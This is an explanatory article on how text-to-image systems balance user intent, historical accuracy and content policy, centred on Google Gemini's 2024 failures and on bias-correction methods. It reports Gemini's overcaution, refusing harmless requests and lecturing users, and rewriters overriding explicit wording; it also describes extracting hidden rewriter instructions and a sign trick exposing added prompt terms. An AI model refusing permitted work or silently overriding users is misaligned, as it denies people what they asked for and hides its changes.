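# User intent, historical accuracy and content policy in text-to-image generation

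## How does a prompt become a picture, and what are the three aims?

A text-to-image system turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. People use these systems to make illustrations, advertisements, diagrams and jokes. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a combined 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the company's programming interface.

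The picture comes from an image generator, a neural network that has learned from images and text which pictures go with which words. In commercial products, a chat model usually reads the request first and may rewrite it, and filters check both the text and the finished picture against the provider's rules.

Providers have three aims for the picture. **User intent** is what the user wants to see, whether the prompt states it or reasonably implies it. **Historical accuracy** is how well the picture matches the known facts about the people, objects and setting it is meant to show. **Content policy** is the provider's rules on what the system may not draw, or may draw only under certain conditions. A picture of a bowl of fruit easily satisfies all three, but other requests are harder. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially varied German soldiers of the Second World War and also refused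 harmless requests.

### One request, stage by stage

OpenAI's developer guide includes an example request for a picture of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The request goes first to a chat model, which can call the image generator as a tool. The chat model decides whether to generate a picture and, if the conversation already contains one, whether to edit it or make a new one. A developer can also force the model to call the generator.

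The chat model then revises the prompt. In the guide's example, the original wording left it unclear which animal wore the scarf, and the revision puts it on the otter. The revision also adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm, which the user had not asked for. Neither change does much harm to a picture of an otter, but the generator now works from instructions that the user did not write.

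Prompt rewriting of this kind is common, and users have varying control over it. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model adds detail to prompts by default for several versions of the company's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 generators. Developers can turn this off, but the pictures may then be of lower quality and match the prompt less closely. They can see the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. Microsoft's Azure cloud service gave users no way to turn off rewriting for DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI generator, and because the rewriting differs from run to run, one prompt could lead to many variants. Rewriting is also a convenient place for a diversity intervention, meaning any instruction, guidance or training meant to vary the sex, ethnicity or other traits of the people in the pictures.

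OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes language-model checks that refuse requests that violate policy before they reach the generator. A separate monitor, a model that can read both text and images, then examines everything that goes into the generator, presumably including the revised prompt if a chat model has rewritten it. If the monitor finds a violation, the generator never runs. Otherwise the generator makes the picture and the monitor examines it before the user sees it, so the system can block a picture it has already made.

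When a request fails, the error message described in OpenAI's image generation guide usually identifies whether the failure was at the input or output stage, and it gives a coarse category such as harassment or violence. The guide also lists two filter settings, a default and a less restrictive one, so what gets blocked can vary even within one company's products.

Two recent additions let the system do more before it draws. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and live web search, so the system can look up what something looked like. GPT-Image-2.6 has a setting for how much the generator plans before rendering. A higher setting helps with dense text and relationships between objects, though OpenAI warns that it can introduce unwanted changes.

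### Diffusion and guidance

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise. During training, the system adds random noise at a random strength to a captioned picture, and the network predicts that noise. The system then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To draw something new, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts. The network also receives the caption at every step, which guides the picture towards what the caption describes.

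That pull is often too weak to give a clear picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthened it with a small change to training: they blanked out the description at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a description and without one. Blanking it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% did worse. At each drawing step the system runs the network twice and combines the two predictions. In the notation of *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), with the symbol for an empty prompt made explicit, the combination is

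$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t \mid y) = \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x_t \mid y) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $y$ is the prompt, $\epsilon(x_t \mid \varnothing)$ is the unconditional prediction, $\epsilon(x_t \mid y)$ is the conditional one, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect. At $s = 1$ the system uses the conditional prediction unchanged. Above 1 it moves past the conditional prediction, further from the unconditional one. (Ho and Salimans write the scale as $1 + w$, so their $w$ is $s - 1$.) GLIDE, DALL·E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

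Raising the guidance scale makes the pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with class labels such as "malamute", and tracked two scores. The Inception score is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence. The Fréchet inception distance compares the whole set of generated pictures with real ones, so it gets worse (higher) when the set becomes too uniform. For pictures 128 pixels wide, generated in 256 steps, the distance was best at a scale of 1.3, where it was 2.43 and the Inception score was 158. At a scale of 5, the pictures matched their labels more clearly and the Inception score rose to 421, but the set as a whole was less like real photographs and the distance rose to 21.53.

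A toy calculation shows how this can bear on pictures of people. In idealised form, guidance makes the probability of a picture proportional to

$$p(x \mid y)\left[\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\right]^{s-1}$$

In an invented example, pictures differ only in the sex of the person, and men appear in 70% of pictures with the caption "doctor" and 50% of all pictures. With $s = 1$, the generator draws men 70% of the time. With $s = 3$, the weights are $0.7 \times 1.4^2 = 1.372$ for men and $0.3 \times 0.6^2 = 0.108$ for women, so the imbalance in the data is amplified and the share of men rises to 93%.

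The effect should be weaker in practice, because real generators only approximate this formula and a white coat and stethoscope identify a doctor of either sex. But Ho and Salimans themselves warned that losing variety could do harm where the data already underrepresent some groups.

### Drawing inside a chat model

In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into its chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E, a diffusion model, with GPT-4o's image generation, an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, as language models do with text. According to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, the model predicts the next part of an image from the parts it has already generated.

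OpenAI published few technical details, but the launch post includes a sample picture of a whiteboard on which OpenAI sketched the idea of one large network that models text, pixels and sound together. The board lists "vast world knowledge" among the advantages. It also lists some drawbacks, along with a suggestion that the network predict a compressed version of the picture and a separate decoder do the final rendering.

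A model's factual knowledge matters most for historical accuracy. A generator that receives only an encoded caption must rely on the pictures that accompanied the phrase "the Founding Fathers" in training to depict those particular men. GPT-4o can also answer questions about who they were, and OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) presents the link between textual and visual knowledge as a main benefit of the design. This link allows facts to inform the picture but does not guarantee that they will.

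The two designs differ less in practice than this suggests. A diffusion generator also benefits from a language model's knowledge if a good prompt rewriter puts the relevant facts into the prompt. In OpenAI's current API, a chat model such as GPT-6.2 Astra calls a separately named image model as a tool. The system card for Images 2.5 does not state whether that model uses diffusion, autoregression or some mixture.

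### What a prompt fixes and what it leaves open

Most disputes about intent and accuracy depend on whether a prompt specifies some attribute of the picture. A prompt can do this explicitly, by naming the attribute, or implicitly, through what its words refer to. If it leaves the attribute open, the prompt is underspecified. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which introduced a test of diversity in generated pictures, gives "firewoman" as a case where the word itself conveys the person's sex and "pope" as one where the model has to rely on context or learned associations. Models did better with explicit attributes, which is part of why rewriting prompts works as a diversity method. The rewrite turns an unstated trait into an instruction.

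Any typed prompt leaves many details of the picture open. For a dataset on how diffusion models fill these gaps, *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) used prompts of 5 to 40 words that deliberately omitted attributes such as gender, age, hair colour, the number of people, the viewpoint or the time of day. The generator has to settle these details itself, because a picture of a person must show them at some age and from some angle.

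The labels therefore apply to attributes more than to whole prompts. *T-DIG* (2026), a paper on varying generated pictures, gives an example in its instructions to a language model that proposes variations. In "a red chair beside a table", the chair's colour is fixed and the table's colour is open. A detail that the prompt fixes also stays fixed when the generator draws it wrongly, so the chair's colour is not open even if the generator keeps drawing blue chairs.

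Over-diversification is the error of varying an attribute that the prompt or the facts had fixed. Under-diversification is the error of drawing the same kind of person every time when the prompt left the attribute open.

### Where a system can enforce each aim

Each part of the system sees something different, and this limits what it can enforce.

| Part of the system | What it has to go on | Aims it can serve |
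|---|---|---|
| Training | Pictures, text and human feedback, but no request yet | All three, but only as general tendencies |
| Chat model and prompt rewriter | The conversation, general knowledge and sometimes web results, but no finished picture | All three, by adding detail, looking up facts or declining |
| Input check | The text and any uploaded images | Content policy |
| Image generator | The final prompt, and the conversation too if drawing happens inside the chat model | User intent and historical accuracy |
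| Output check | The finished picture | Content policy, and in principle the other two |

Of the three aims, content policy has the most steps devoted to it alone. OpenAI first filters harmful and sensitive material out of the training data, then applies the policy again through refusals, the input check and the output check. Checking both the prompt and the picture helps because a harmless-sounding prompt can produce a picture that violates the policy. In tests of Images 2.0, OpenAI found that the prompt layer and the image layer each caught cases that the other missed.

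OpenAI's account describes no such check for historical accuracy. The output monitor is the only part in the table that examines the finished picture before the user sees it, and OpenAI describes it as a policy check, so a picture of George Washington wearing a wristwatch would pass. Users can at least judge whether a picture matches their intent and ask for a change, but only if the system has produced one.

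Content rules can depend on context that is hard to judge from one line of text. In March 2025 OpenAI allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings but not in clear praise of extremist agendas. A historically accurate picture of a German officer in 1943 will probably include Nazi insignia, so whether the policy permits it depends on the user's purpose, and a history teacher and a propagandist might type the same prompt. OpenAI also allowed pictures of adult public figures, which its DALL·E products had tried to block entirely, and let those figures opt out. It refused requests for the style of a living artist.

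### Four prompts

A user who types "a doctor" wants someone recognisable as a doctor and has not specified sex, ethnicity or age. Content policy forbids nothing here. Historical accuracy constrains the coat and the instruments but not the person, since doctors of every description exist. Accuracy could also mean matching the real share of women among doctors, but the prompt does not give a country or a year. OpenAI declines to name a correct balance and concedes that its choices may not match the population of any particular region.

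So the aims do not conflict over this prompt, but they leave some details open, and the provider's defaults fill them in. OpenAI says its goal is to show a relevant range of people rather than the most common kind every time. No single picture can show a range, so the company had to generate 20 images for each test prompt. In March 2025, GPT-4o produced more than one gender for 46% of the prompts about one person, and 79% of the people it drew were men. OpenAI acknowledged that it had more work to do.

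In the prompt **"A white veterinarian with a dog,"** the user specifies the veterinarian's ethnicity but not their sex or age, the dog's breed or the room. Following the prompt exactly is compatible with all three aims, since white veterinarians exist and the image would break none of the content rules above.

The system can still get it wrong. A rewriter with a blanket instruction to vary ethnicity will override the word "white". A filter that treats any mention of race as a warning sign will refuse a request that the content policy allows, which is called over-refusal. A check of the picture alone will miss the first mistake, because a picture of a Black veterinarian with a dog is unobjectionable. Catching it requires comparing the picture with the prompt.

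The prompt **"The Founding Fathers"** does not describe anyone's appearance, apart from the hint in "Fathers". It refers to specific eighteenth-century American statesmen, all white men, and most people who type it presumably want to see those men. User intent and historical accuracy therefore call for the same picture, and no content policy rule applies. OpenAI treats the prompt as historically well-specified and expects no demographic variation. On its test of such prompts, GPT-4o matched the expected attributes 97% of the time and DALL·E 3 92%.

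The prompt still leaves much open. The picture could show the signing of the Declaration of Independence or the Constitutional Convention eleven years later, and either scene needs period clothing and no fifty-star flag. A rewriter that looks only for stated attributes will mistakenly treat the prompt like "a doctor", because neither states an ethnicity. To tell them apart, it has to know what the phrase refers to.

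The prompt "The Founding Fathers played by an all-female cast" explicitly asks for women. A check against portraits of Washington and Jefferson would wrongly mark the picture as false, because it purports to show actresses in a production. Historical accuracy applies to the costumes and perhaps the set, but the casting does not violate it.

A small change in wording creates a conflict between user intent and historical accuracy. A user who types "The Founding Fathers as women" wants a picture of the founders themselves that deliberately contradicts the historical record. OpenAI expects its model to follow the user in such cases, "even if that means being historically inaccurate". Its launch showcase included a similarly deliberate inaccuracy, a picture of Karl Marx hurrying through the car park of the Mall of America with bags of luxury goods.

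The prompt also does not specify the ethnicity of the actresses, who would be playing white men. Some users will imagine women who resemble the originals apart from their sex, and others a production that departs from the originals more freely. A chat model can ask the user or look for a hint earlier in the conversation, but a generator that receives only the prompt has to choose one interpretation.

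## What went wrong with Google Gemini's pictures of people in 2024?

On 1 February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. The pictures came from an updated version of Imagen 2, its image generator at the time. Some later papers name Imagen 3, but that model did not reach Gemini until August. The feature was free, but the news site The Decoder reported that Google restricted it to adults and left out the EU, the UK and Switzerland. In its announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, Google promised "wide-ranging visuals" and described filters against pictures of named people and safeguards to limit violent, offensive or sexually explicit content. It did not mention that it had also tuned the system to vary the people in the pictures.

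### The pictures that spread

Complaints took almost three weeks to attract wide attention. Robertson's *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (The Verge, 21 February) reports that a former Google employee had posted Gemini's images for prompts such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman". Most or all of the women appeared to be people of colour. Right-wing accounts on X repeated the criticism and then extended it to images of historical subjects.

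The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) covers the best-known examples. A viral post showed four results for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America": a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial-era clothes. The same account posted pictures of a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as pope. One of Robertson's colleagues asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got illustrations of what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got pictures that Gemini described as "diverse", including what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although the first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922.

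Not all of these pictures are equally wrong. The Founding Fathers were all white, but a Black pope or a Black Viking is possible. The Post pointed out that although the Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, several of the likely candidates to succeed Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. It also cited archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. Still, a user who asks for a Viking and gets no one who looks Scandinavian has received a misleading set of pictures.

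Nobody measured how often Gemini made these mistakes. Before the pause, a Post reporter got pictures of white people when asking for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and several other subjects. Robertson's request for "the Founding Fathers" produced group scenes of almost exclusively white men. The Verge's own test shows that the pictures of soldiers were not a hoax. But people share the most striking results, so the viral posts are weak evidence of how a typical request turned out.

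Gemini also refused requests. Fox Business reported in *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* that when a journalist asked for a picture of a white person, the chatbot declined on the grounds that such a picture "embodies a stereotyped view of whiteness". It also declined to draw a Black person, but offered to show images celebrating Black people's diversity and achievement, and supplied some when the user accepted. DiResta recalls in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that other users received altered versions even when they explicitly asked for white Founding Fathers or male popes.

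By 21 February Gemini was refusing some historical requests. It would not draw Vikings for one Verge reporter, and on a desktop computer it refused Robertson's requests for German soldiers of the Nazi period and "an American president from the 1800s". Google had promised that day to improve such depictions immediately, so these refusals may have been a stopgap.

### Google's explanation

Google at first partly defended Gemini, saying that drawing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" because people around the world used it, but that it was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, added that Google would keep varying the people in open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would tune the system further for historical prompts. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) prints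 his full statement. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave a fuller account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the known failures of earlier image generators, such as sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted users who asked for football players to see people of more than one ethnicity. But he said that users who asked for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have got exactly that.

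Raghavan named two faults. The tuning meant to vary the people in the pictures failed to account for cases that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it wrongly treated some harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them. He did not explain why the model had become more cautious. The Associated Press article *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called his account a "partial explanation".

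The first fault is over-diversification. To fix it, Google needed a correction that applied to "a football player" but not to "a German soldier from 1943", which takes some knowledge of history. The system needed no such knowledge when a user had typed "white", so the altered pictures that DiResta describes point to a more basic failure than ignorance of the eighteenth century.

The second fault was over-refusal, which better historical knowledge would not have reduced. Google had to change what the system treated as sensitive, for example by training it on harmless requests that it had wrongly refused.

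Gemini drew historically inaccurate people and refused harmless requests, and fixing one fault would not have fixed the other. If Google had only removed the diversity interventions, Gemini might still have lectured users who asked for a white person. If it had only relaxed the refusals, Gemini would have answered more requests for German soldiers with historically inaccurate pictures. A hasty fix can also replace one fault with the other. For example, when Gemini declined to draw Vikings, it avoided an inaccurate picture but refused a harmless request.

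### Did Gemini add hidden words to prompts?

Raghavan wrote of "tuning" but did not mention changing users' prompts. Many outsiders still concluded that Gemini had quietly added terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to prompts before passing them to the image generator. Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms to the Post. Google might have added words at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have generated, say, ten pictures, ranked those with darker-skinned people higher and displayed the top four.

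Ranking can only select from pictures the generator has already drawn. It seems unlikely that Imagen 2 would often draw a Founding Father in a Native American headdress without being told to, so words added to the prompt are a more likely explanation for that picture than ranking.

OpenAI had set a precedent in July 2022, when it began inserting hidden diversity terms into prompts for DALL·E 2. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested its successor, DALL·E 3, in spring 2024 and could read the rewritten prompts. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", while the rewrite of "rich people" did not mention diversity. Their tests show that a competitor used the method and that small changes in wording could trigger it, but Baum and Villasenor did not examine Gemini's prompts.

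Ars Technica relied on the OpenAI precedent and on a user who claimed to have gotten Gemini to describe its own instructions. The user's claim is weak evidence, because chat models can invent plausible descriptions of how they work. Other users reported that when they ended a prompt with the words "with a sign that says", any terms Gemini had added appeared on the sign in the picture. One request for a historically accurate medieval English king reportedly produced a sign reading "black african". If genuine, these signs are much more direct evidence, but they come from scattered reports, not a controlled test.

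The most detailed account is Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, published by the newsletter Pirate Wires in March 2024 and based on unnamed people close to the project. By this account, when a user asked for a picture, Gemini sent the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts for diversity. Google had trained the smaller model with LoRA, a low-compute way to adapt an existing model, on examples generated by a third model, which was given several pages of diversity instructions. The smaller model would turn "Show me an auto mechanic" into several prompts, including one for an Asian mechanic in overalls and another for an African American woman holding a wrench. The image generator then checked the prompts against safety policy, drew the pictures and checked those too. Solana's sources also said that people had warned the team about "overdiversification" before launch.

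Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity programmes, and Google never confirmed the design. However, the account is specific and compatible with Raghavan's, since "tuning" could easily describe training a rewriter. Prompt rewriting is probably the main reason for the wrong pictures, but the only evidence for the three-model design and the claimed early warning is anonymous testimony in one outlet.

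Rewriting explains the refusals less well. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* blames rewriting for both problems, and presents the rewriting as fact without attributing the claim to Google. But a rewriter that replaced "a white man" with "a diverse group of men" would normally lead to a picture of the wrong people. It would not by itself make Gemini explain why pictures of white people are harmful. Google's description of two separate faults fits the reports better.

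### A hidden agenda or a clumsy correction?

Many critics, mostly on the political right, saw deliberate bias against white people. Elon Musk, who owns X and a competing AI company, posted a cartoon that put Gemini and OpenAI on a path labelled "Woke Racist". The New York Post ran one of Gemini's images on its front page. *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) quoted former employees who blamed a company culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. A 2025 US executive order used such pictures as an example of ideological bias in AI.

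These critics had some evidence. Gemini treated requests for white and Black people differently in the Fox test, and it overrode explicit requests for white historical figures. If Solana's sources are right about the warning, Google also launched the feature knowing it had a problem.

But the lopsided behaviour does not show that anyone wanted these particular results. Nobody hoping to flatter minorities would have chosen to draw them as Nazi soldiers, as the libertarian magazine Reason also argued against the idea that Google was rewriting history for progressive ends. In the Semafor article *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, Albergotti (2024) argued that no one at Google had set out to draw Black Vikings or a female pope, and attributed the results to technical errors by a company in a hurry. Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety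 at OpenAI, told Platformer that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that the staff probably lacked the time and resources to do it properly.

Robertson objected to the pictures for almost the opposite reason to Musk's. In Robertson's view, showing Black and Native American women in the Senate of the 1800s hides the discrimination that kept them out, so the pictures failed the groups that the intervention was supposed to serve.

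A clumsy correction explains the pictures better than the critics' claim about Google's culture does. Their claim is more plausible as an explanation for the launch, because staff who worried mainly about too little diversity might not have tested for too much. The public evidence does not establish how much this happened.

Accounts of the affair often include a complaint from India, although it concerned how cautiously Gemini answered political questions in text, not the accuracy of its pictures. On 23 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the country's minister of state for information technology, accused Google of breaking Rule 3(1)(b) of India's rules for online intermediaries, as well as criminal law. Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024) reported that a journalist had asked Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi and received an unflattering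 answer, while the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy got a guarded one. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) gives the question as whether Modi's policies were "fascist". In March the government issued an advisory telling AI platforms not to permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections.

In *We are the AI Problem*, the legal scholars Jacobi and Sag (2024) argue that the technology was not chiefly at fault. They trace what they call "the Black Nazi Problem" to four causes and to developers' subsequent overcorrection. First, training data reflect centuries of white male dominance. Second, society is still unequal. Third, people have contradictory aspirations, wanting both historical accuracy and a more diverse world than the one that existed. Fourth, image generators drift towards the statistical average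 of their data, which may not match what people now value.

This explains well why Google wanted a correction, but it explains the soldiers less convincingly. Jacobi and Sag describe diversity and historical accuracy as inherently conflicting goals, but hardly anyone who wants more women in pictures of doctors also wants more Black men in pictures of the Wehrmacht. The two goals mostly apply to different prompts, which Gemini failed to distinguish.

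### How pictures of people returned

Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024) reported that on 26 February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly". He said Google hoped to have it back within weeks, but it took six months.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff the following evening about Gemini's text answers as well as its pictures, in a message that Albergotti published in full. He wrote that some responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable", and that "we got it wrong". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, more thorough evaluations and more red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. He did not say which responses he meant or what had caused them.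 A reorganisation in April included changes to Google's work on responsible AI, but Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that its purpose was to move faster and execute better, so it may have had little to do with the pictures.

Gemini began generating pictures of people again in late August 2024, using a new generator, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying subscribers, starting in English. The company said that it had made technical improvements, expanded its evaluation sets, run red-teaming exercises and adopted product principles, including that the user stays in control and can ask for changes. Gemini still would not draw photorealistic identifiable people, children, or excessively violent or sexual scenes. The announcement did not include test results or explain how Google had changed the tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people, so readers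 could not tell whether the company had fixed both faults.

In October 2024 Google gave free users Imagen 3 but kept pictures of people for subscribers, according to PhoneArena's *All Gemini users around the world get access to Imagen 3*. *Gemini's free version just removed a major limitation* (2025) reported that most free users could generate people by February 2025. In December 2025 Google opened image generation to Workspace users of all ages, including school pupils. Google's *Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app* (2025) includes a sample prompt for a public square in ancient Rome, the kind of historical scene that had embarrassed the company less than two years earlier.

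During the pause, Platformer suggested personalisation as a long-term remedy, since a chatbot that has no information about its user cannot reliably predict whom that user expects to see. In 2026 Google made a version of Gemini's image generation that draws on Gmail, Google Photos and other account data free to eligible US users aged 13 or over, according to The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini's personalized image generation free for all US users*. Such data might help a system infer what someone means by "a family at dinner", but an accurate picture of a German soldier in 1943 should not depend on who requests it.

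## Why did corrections for bias overshoot?

Providers began varying the people in generated pictures because their generators kept drawing the same kind of person, as many still do in 2026. The corrections range from extra words in the prompt to changes inside the network. Most change people's attributes without checking whether the prompt already determines those attributes.

### What generators draw by default

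In March 2025 OpenAI compared DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o on prompts that did not describe the people to be shown. Some asked for one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and others for a group, such as three construction workers.

| | DALL·E 3, one person | GPT-4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
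| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| White people | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The shares of men and white people are calculated across all the pictures, so they can hide what happens with any one prompt. A generator that drew only male plumbers and only female nurses could look balanced overall. OpenAI therefore used two other measures, based on its 20 pictures for each prompt.

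One is the share of prompts with mixed results. It is lenient, because 19 men and one woman count as mixed. The other is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the possible groups. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $k$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of pictures showing group $i$. Twenty men give an entropy of 0, 19 men and one woman give 0.29, and ten of each give 1.

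These measures show that GPT-4o's imbalance depended heavily on the prompt. If it had drawn men 79% of the time whatever the prompt, the chance of 20 men in a row would have been $0.79^{20}$, or just under 1%, and about 99% of prompts would have produced both men and women. Only 46% did, and for the rest the model drew the same gender every time.

GPT-4o's pictures were still more varied than DALL·E 3's on every measure in the table. The share of Black people in pictures of one person rose from 0% to 19%, but the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%.

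OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its latest generators. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers safety tests but gives no demographic results. The card for Images 2.5, released in September 2026, gives none either. The newer figures come from outside researchers, who used different prompts and ways of classifying people, so their figures cannot be combined with OpenAI's to show a trend.

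*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two commercial generators with prompts that didn't specify sex or race ("a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", each with the word "photorealistic"). Each generator produced 1,600 images, and face-analysis software estimated each person's sex and race. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew white people 96.9% of the time and men 70.6% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew white people 95.9% of the time, but men only 6.3% of the time. Small changes in wording greatly affected the results from OpenAI's generator, which drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and 27.5% of the time for "someone".

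Pictures of groups are more balanced than pictures of one person. For *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) asked image models to illustrate software engineering lectures. GPT Image 2 drew a man in 125 of its 134 pictures of one person (93%), although men make up about 74% of US bachelor's students in computer science. In its group pictures, 52% of the people were men, and most groups had a range of skin tones. Google's Imagen 4 drew men in about three-quarters of its pictures of one person, but it drew women in all ten of those for prompts about using AI.

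The pattern extends beyond OpenAI and Google. Midjourney drew a man in 73.9% of 134 pictures for occupation prompts that did not specify sex, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 pictures from four generations of Stable Diffusion and found men in 76.4% of them, and in 57.6% of those for historically female occupations. SDXL was more skewed than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

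Part of the skew comes from training data, but generators can also exaggerate it. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, cites a case in which women made up 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" but only about 10% of the generated ones. According to the survey, the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator, can associate "doctor" with men before image generation starts. The generator then tends to favour the most common kind of person in its data. Filtering the training data can add to the problem, as OpenAI reported in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*.

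### Adding words to the prompt

A provider can counter these defaults without retraining by changing the generator's input. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* for prompts that described a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

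The announcement did not explain the technique. The usual account is that OpenAI appended words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts. That fits OpenAI's statement that the technique worked "at the system level", which suggests that the company had not retrained the generator. It also fits one user's complaint on OpenAI's developer forum the same month that a character's ethnicity changed from picture to picture. Both are circumstantial evidence, because neither shows the added words.

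The announced condition protects explicit requests such as "a white veterinarian", but not prompts such as "the Founding Fathers", which imply the subjects' ethnicity without stating it.

There is more evidence about the instructions given to the chat model that rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI did not publish them, but Derek Leben extracted a version in December 2023 and described it with Vincent Conitzer two months later. According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), which summarises their account, the instructions required the model to specify people's gender and ancestry, and to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability".

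A chat model can misreport its own instructions, but the rewritten prompts are consistent with what it reported. In January 2024 a developer asked for a picture of a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The developer had not mentioned ethnicity and asked whether it could stay unspecified.

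Conitzer and Leben reported that the rule to assign ancestries with equal probability had disappeared from the chat model's instructions by January 2024. OpenAI's later tests support this, since 90% of DALL·E 3's pictures of one person showed a white person. That result would be unlikely if the chat model had still been following the rule.

### Changing how the generator draws

Developers who can modify the generator can also correct bias without changing the user's prompt. Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, steers each generation step towards one description, such as "female person", and away from its opposite. A random choice sets the direction for each picture. With even odds and strong enough steering, about half of a large set of firefighter pictures will show women.

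Smith and colleagues note that such steering can change a person's sex while keeping the rest of the scene, but that it slows image generation. They also describe automated methods that add random attributes when a neutral profession is detected. A profession is a narrower trigger than any mention of a person, but it can still appear in a prompt about the past. A system triggered by "blacksmith" would also be triggered by "a blacksmith at the court of Henry VIII" unless something else prevented it.

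Fine-tuning builds the correction into the network. A method that Shen and colleagues proposed in 2023 compares the mix of people in generated pictures with a target mix, such as half men and half women, and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the difference. The user's prompt does not change, so there is no rewritten text to inspect. The adjustment might also affect pictures of medieval knights, even if the training prompts were all about modern occupations, but Shen and colleagues do not report a test of this.

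A third approach edits the encoded prompt. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, began with example prompts that state a person's sex or ethnicity, such as "an Asian man holding a phone". A text encoder turned each prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Fu and colleagues then looked for a smaller set of directions that would keep most of the information in the embeddings but remove what distinguished the demographic groups. In mathematical terms, they chose a matrix $P$ to solve

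$$\min_{P^{\top}P=I}\; -\mathrm{Tr}(P^{\top}\Sigma_X P)+\lambda\lVert BP\rVert_F^2$$

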